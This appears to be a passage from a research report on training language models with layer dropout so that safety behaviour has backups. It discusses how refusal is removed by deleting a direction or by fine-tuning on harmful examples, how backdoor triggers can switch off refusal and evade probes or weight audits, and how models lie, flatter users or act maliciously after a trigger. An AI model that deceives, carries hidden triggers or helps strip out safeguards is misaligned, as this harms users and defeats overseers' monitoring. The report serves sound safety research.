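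The paper concludes that safety learned from refusals alone is fragile and that combined data spreads safety more widely inside the model. The experiment does not fully support either conclusion, because it included no pretraining version that added refusals without rephrasing and did not measure how widely safety had spread.

The edit may also have deleted the wrong direction in some models. To find the direction to delete, the experimenters subtracted each set's average from that set's vectors, then took the direction along which the results varied most. That subtraction removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which is how Arditi and colleagues define the refusal direction. Qwen3, an ordinary open model in the same comparison, lost no refusals. A version that survived the edit may have had safety behaviour spread well across its layers, or the edit may have deleted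 a direction other than the refusal direction.

This study also excluded attackers who fine-tune the model. Varied data might help against them for a reason unrelated to redundancy. If filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples can teach it to comply but can't supply all the missing knowledge. Layer dropout during safety training would leave dangerous knowledge in the model.

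### Fine-tuning tests of methods that drop parts

The methods closest to layer dropout provide almost no evidence about harmful fine-tuning. A footnote in *Beyond Surface Alignment* places harmful fine-tuning outside the scope of DeepRefusal, which erases the refusal direction at random. Ying and colleagues assume that someone attacking a Mask2Shield model removes neurons but does not retrain the model. Huang and colleagues tested their attention-head dropout by removing heads and running jailbreaks.

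NeuronGuard comes closer to testing whether redundancy survives fine-tuning, because its safety training runs alongside fine-tuning for a harmless task. Jailbreaks rarely succeeded even after Gao and colleagues made ten passes over 2,000 examples of such a task. In many training steps, the gradients for the task and for safety conflicted, so learning the task would have undone some of the safety training. NeuronGuard removes the conflicting part from one of the two gradients, chosen at random.

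This shows that refusal can survive harmless fine-tuning while safety training continues. Someone who downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it on harmful examples would leave out the safety training. There seems to be no published measurement of how many harmful examples it then takes to remove refusal from models trained with layers, heads or neurons missing.

### How to measure the difference

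Redundancy might raise the number of harmful examples needed to remove a model's refusals, since a redundant model probably starts with a larger refusal margin. Liu and colleagues found that dropout made facts in BERT slightly harder to change with one gradient-based editing method. But redundancy might make no practical difference, because a few retrained layers can override all the others. It most likely gives some protection against a handful of harmful examples and very little against a hundred.

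A direct test would fine-tune models with and without layer dropout on increasing numbers of harmful examples. Let $N$ be the number at which half of the original refusals have disappeared. The result of interest is the ratio

$$\frac{N_{\text{with layer dropout}}}{N_{\text{without}}}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean the backups add nothing. If $N$ rose from 8 to 16, the ratio would be 2, which might protect a careless customer but would hardly slow an attacker with 100 examples. Harmful compliance should be measured the same way, because Qwen2.5-14B lost most of its refusals in the last-layer test but gave almost no unsafe answers.

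Testing with only one number of harmful examples could be misleading. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method meant to preserve refusal, uses 10 in its stress test. On Llama-3.1-8B, freezing layers 0 to 17 would look like a success with 10 examples but a failure with 25.

The comparison also needs a control model trained without layer dropout but given enough extra safety training to match the refusal margin. Otherwise a higher $N$ might reflect more confident refusals rather than backups. The attacker should choose the learning rate and number of passes separately for each model, since settings that work well on an ordinary model may be too weak for one trained with layer dropout. With three models, eight dataset sizes and three runs of each, testing one choice of settings would take 72 short fine-tunes. Repeating these fine-tunes with only the last layer trainable would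 show whether layer dropout makes refusal harder to override.

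## Behaviour other than refusal and the risk of fixing mistakes in place

Developers also train models to be honest, to contradict users who are wrong and to avoid harmful aims in general. Layer dropout could in principle add backups for any of these behaviours, because it only needs training examples with suitable answers. But it would also add backups for any mistakes the model learns from those examples.

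### Measuring honesty, flattery and broad misalignment

Refusal is unusually convenient to study because it is easy to recognise and researchers can usually find a direction that controls it. Researchers now have similar measures for some other behaviours.

One behaviour other than refusal is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) counted how often models agreed with claims such as "18 − 12 = 5", using only questions that the models answered correctly when asked neutrally. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) tests honesty by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states in neutral conditions.

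Broad misalignment is harder to define. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) measured it with an automatic judge that scores each answer for alignment and coherence.

The layers in the table come from these studies and, for lying, from *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025).

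| Behaviour | Measure | Where the signal appears |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with false claims | Share of known falsehoods the model accepts | Clearly distinct from genuine agreement in layers 20–30 of Qwen3-30B |
| Excessive praise | Share of replies that a classifier flags | By layer 8 of the same model |
| Lying | Statements under pressure that contradict neutral ones | Steady from layer 15 to layer 31 |
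| Broad misalignment | Share of answers judged coherent but misaligned | Strong around layer 23 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B |

A natural counterpart to the refusal gap for sycophancy would be

$$A = \Pr[\text{agree} \mid \text{claim true}] - \Pr[\text{agree} \mid \text{claim false}]$$

A model that always agrees or always disagrees scores 0. After removing layers, an experimenter would have to check again that the model can answer the questions correctly, because a model that had lost the ability to subtract could be mistaken for a sycophantic one.

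The evidence for a controlling direction is weaker for honesty than for refusal. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, steering a model along a lying direction lowered its honesty rate to 0%. *Rift* (2026), however, found a direction in small models that distinguished lies from honest answers well (0.93, where 0.5 is chance) but did not control whether the models lied. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the direction did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it did not restore the truth in any of eight attempts. This is a problem for methods that erase a direction during training, but not for layer dropout, which doesn't need one.

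*Depth-Wise Activation Steering* hints that several layers can influence honesty. In six of seven models, spreading steering towards honesty across layers worked better than applying the same total strength at a single layer. However, this steering is added from outside, so the result doesn't show that the model has backups of its own.

A backup against sycophancy could also be too crude. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine similarity about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). If layer dropout moved resistance to sycophancy into early layers, as schedules that mostly drop late layers might, those layers might only be able to suppress agreement in general. The model would then contradict users who were right, the equivalent of over-refusal. This is conjecture, since training might also make the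 early layers distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

A developer would need separate examples for each kind of sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues were able to increase or reduce false agreement and praise independently, so backups against one may not protect against the other.

### Backups for whatever the data teach

The mathematics of layer dropout is the same whether or not the trained behaviour is desirable. Suppose 100 of 9,700 safety examples wrongly teach a model to refuse questions about medicine doses. In the toy model with a drop rate of 0.2, if only one layer carries this rule, the average loss on each of those examples is 0.139, the same as for a correct refusal carried by one layer, so training favours backups for the mistaken rule too.

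The 100 mistaken examples would contribute a fiftieth as much training pressure as 5,000 correct ones. But the mistaken rule could use the backups already built by training on the correct examples. The model would only need to learn that questions about doses count as harmful, and every layer that can produce a refusal would then produce one for those questions.

A backdoor is a more serious case. An attacker slips examples into the training data so that a secret phrase changes the model's behaviour, for instance by switching off refusal. If training drops layers on those examples, the model has to learn to respond to the phrase with layers missing.

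### Does dropout make unwanted behaviour harder to remove?

The most direct evidence comes from a study of image classifiers. In *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to give a preset wrong label to trigger images, each made by combining two ordinary ones. The owner of a stolen classifier can identify it by its answers to those images. The researchers masked random weights during training to make this watermark harder to remove.

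After further fine-tuning, the trigger worked about 10% more often on average in networks trained with masking, and over 20% more often on the CIFAR-100 image collection. The difference was larger after pruning. With 80% of weights removed from a classifier trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the trigger's success rate was over 90% with the protective training and under 20% without it. Wen and colleagues attribute the pruning result to both the combined images and the masking, so it doesn't show the effect of masking alone.

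Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, found the opposite of what this suggests. They removed programming ability from language models by pruning neurons that mattered more for code than for other text. Their measure was the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text.

| Model | Dropout in training | Gap, feed-forward neurons pruned | Gap, attention neurons pruned |
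|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | Yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to create redundancy and make a model's abilities harder to separate. Instead, pruning feed-forward neurons was more selective in the models trained with dropout, and the researchers suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. The comparison is weak because the models also differ in architecture and training. For attention neurons, pruning was less selective in the models trained with dropout.

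A model can have both specialised neurons and backups. The experimenters recalculated each neuron's importance after every round of pruning, partly because backups can take over from pruned parts. If a behaviour has three copies, each in its own specialised neurons, a single round of pruning would remove only one, but repeated rounds could remove all three with little other damage.

The earlier fact-editing experiment gives weak evidence of entrenchment in language models. The targeted masks used in safety training made refusal much harder to prune, and they don't seem to require that the trained behaviour be good. But none of these experiments dropped whole layers or tried to remove a harmful behaviour from a language model trained with dropout.

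### What developers would lose

Several repairs that take little compute work because the unwanted behaviour depends on a small part of the model. *SafeSeek* (2026) found that planted triggers depended on very few components, which could be removed without harming general ability. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reduced over-refusal by deleting one direction. Haseeb and Tahir reduced broad misalignment by replacing the outputs of five attention heads, all in layers 17 to 22, with those from the original model.

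| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

A developer who removes a mistake this way does much the same thing as an attacker who removes refusal, so if layer dropout protects against the attack, it will probably also obstruct the developer's repair. The single-direction repair for over-refusal might be an exception, since layer dropout alone could leave every layer writing along the same direction.

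Repairs can fail even without layer dropout. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a small set of directions linked to reckless advice in Qwen2.5-14B and removed them at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48. Removing them throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

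Three attempts to edit the weights afterwards also failed. All three targeted directions that overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance, so they may have missed the cause. Their failure doesn't show that the model had backups, only that layer dropout wouldn't take away a dependable method of repair.

Fine-tuning is a more promising way to correct mistakes. If a hundred harmful examples can override redundant refusals, a hundred corrective examples might override a redundant mistake. But the old mechanism could remain in the model. In the last-layer experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal disappeared although 31 of the 32 layers were unchanged. If a developer overrode a mistaken rule in the same way, the rule might return after later training or under an unusual prompt.

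### Retraining and selective dropout

A developer who finds a mistake could correct the data and train again. This is practical for safety fine-tuning, because retraining a saved copy of the earlier model on a few thousand examples takes little compute. It is much less practical for pretraining, and it doesn't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Retraining also requires the developer to find nearly all the bad data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers by planting a trigger in 1% of the training images, then retraining from scratch without the bad images that a developer was assumed to have found. Even when the developer had found 80% of them, retraining did not remove the trigger's effect. If 500 of 50,000 images were bad, 100 would remain, and the model could learn the trigger again from those.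 If the retraining used layer dropout, the model might also relearn backups of the trigger behaviour across its layers.

Another method weakens the weights most specific to the bad examples the developer has identified. It removed the trigger when the developer had identified only 10% of the bad examples. But it lowered overall accuracy, and it failed completely on a different problem, in which half the images in each of two classes had swapped labels. Because it relies on finding weights specific to the bad examples, it might also work less well if training had spread the trigger widely.

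Correction is easier when the developer knows exactly what is wrong. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues planted a trigger in a tiny four-layer model that continues number sequences (*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, 2024). Fine-tuning on corrected versions of the bad examples and the rest of the data reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.50% to zero, while accuracy stayed at 97%. Fine-tuning on the corrected examples alone also removed the trigger, but accuracy fell to 77.62%. Nobody has repeated this on a model trained with layer dropout.

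Developers could also restrict layer dropout to examples that people have checked, which would have to include both harmless and harmful requests. This would reduce the pressure to build backups for errors in unchecked data, but backups built for correct refusals could still support those errors. The people checking might also miss a trigger designed to look innocent.

Some existing methods tie dropout to particular examples for the opposite purpose, to confine what the model learns from them. Example-tied dropout gives each training example its own small set of weights and deletes those weights after training. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' number model, this cut the trigger's success rate from 99.50% to 0.16%, but accuracy also fell from 96.97% to 36.41%. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) had better results with a related method on short stories. Dropping the reserved neurons removed much of the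 memorised text, and the model still predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally.

A developer might therefore spread checked behaviour across layers while confining what the model learns from unchecked data to parts that can be deleted later. No published experiment combines the two methods, and the collapse in accuracy suggests that confinement is hard to do well.

### Monitoring a model with several carriers

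Developers can monitor a model by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Backups could make this easier because several layers would carry the same signal. Averaging readings from four layers halves the noise if each layer's noise is independent, but it helps little if all four copy one earlier detector, because they also copy its errors.

Reading several layers already works well in ordinary models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six layers between 30% and 90% of a model's depth. On a test in which AI agents secretly pursued a forbidden side task, their best probe scored 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions (50% is chance). In another test, two models used identical words to deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe distinguished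 the lie from the honest denial with a score of 99.5%, which no monitor could do from the words alone. These results don't show whether a redundant model would be easier to read, because the experiment did not compare models with different amounts of redundancy.

A probe can also miss a signal that strongly affects the output. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 assembled the signal, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The trigger was still not redundant, because the whole signal then passed through a single token position, and corrupting that position at any layer stopped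 the switch.

In layers 17 to 26, probes trained to recognise French classified the text as English, even though the signal for French was already there. A monitor that checks for the trigger's eventual result would have missed that signal. Such a monitor would work in other cases. For example, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a model to act maliciously after a trigger, and activity along a known "evil" direction rose sharply when the trigger appeared. If several backups respond to the same trigger, a probe could detect some and miss others.

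Backups also make it harder to test what a signal does. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that information in pretrained models can survive deletion of the direction a probe uses to read it. An auditor who deletes part of a model and sees no change can't conclude that the part did nothing, just as a biologist can't when deleting a gene has no visible effect. Layer dropout would probably make such ambiguous results more common.

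Checking more places also requires deciding how to combine the readings. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched model weights for words belonging to a planted trigger, without running the model. In eight models trained with a penalty that defeated the method, a search that kept only the highest score across all locations missed the trigger, but in all eight the trigger still ranked first at some individual location. An auditor who doesn't know which location to trust would have to investigate the top candidates from each, including many false alarms.
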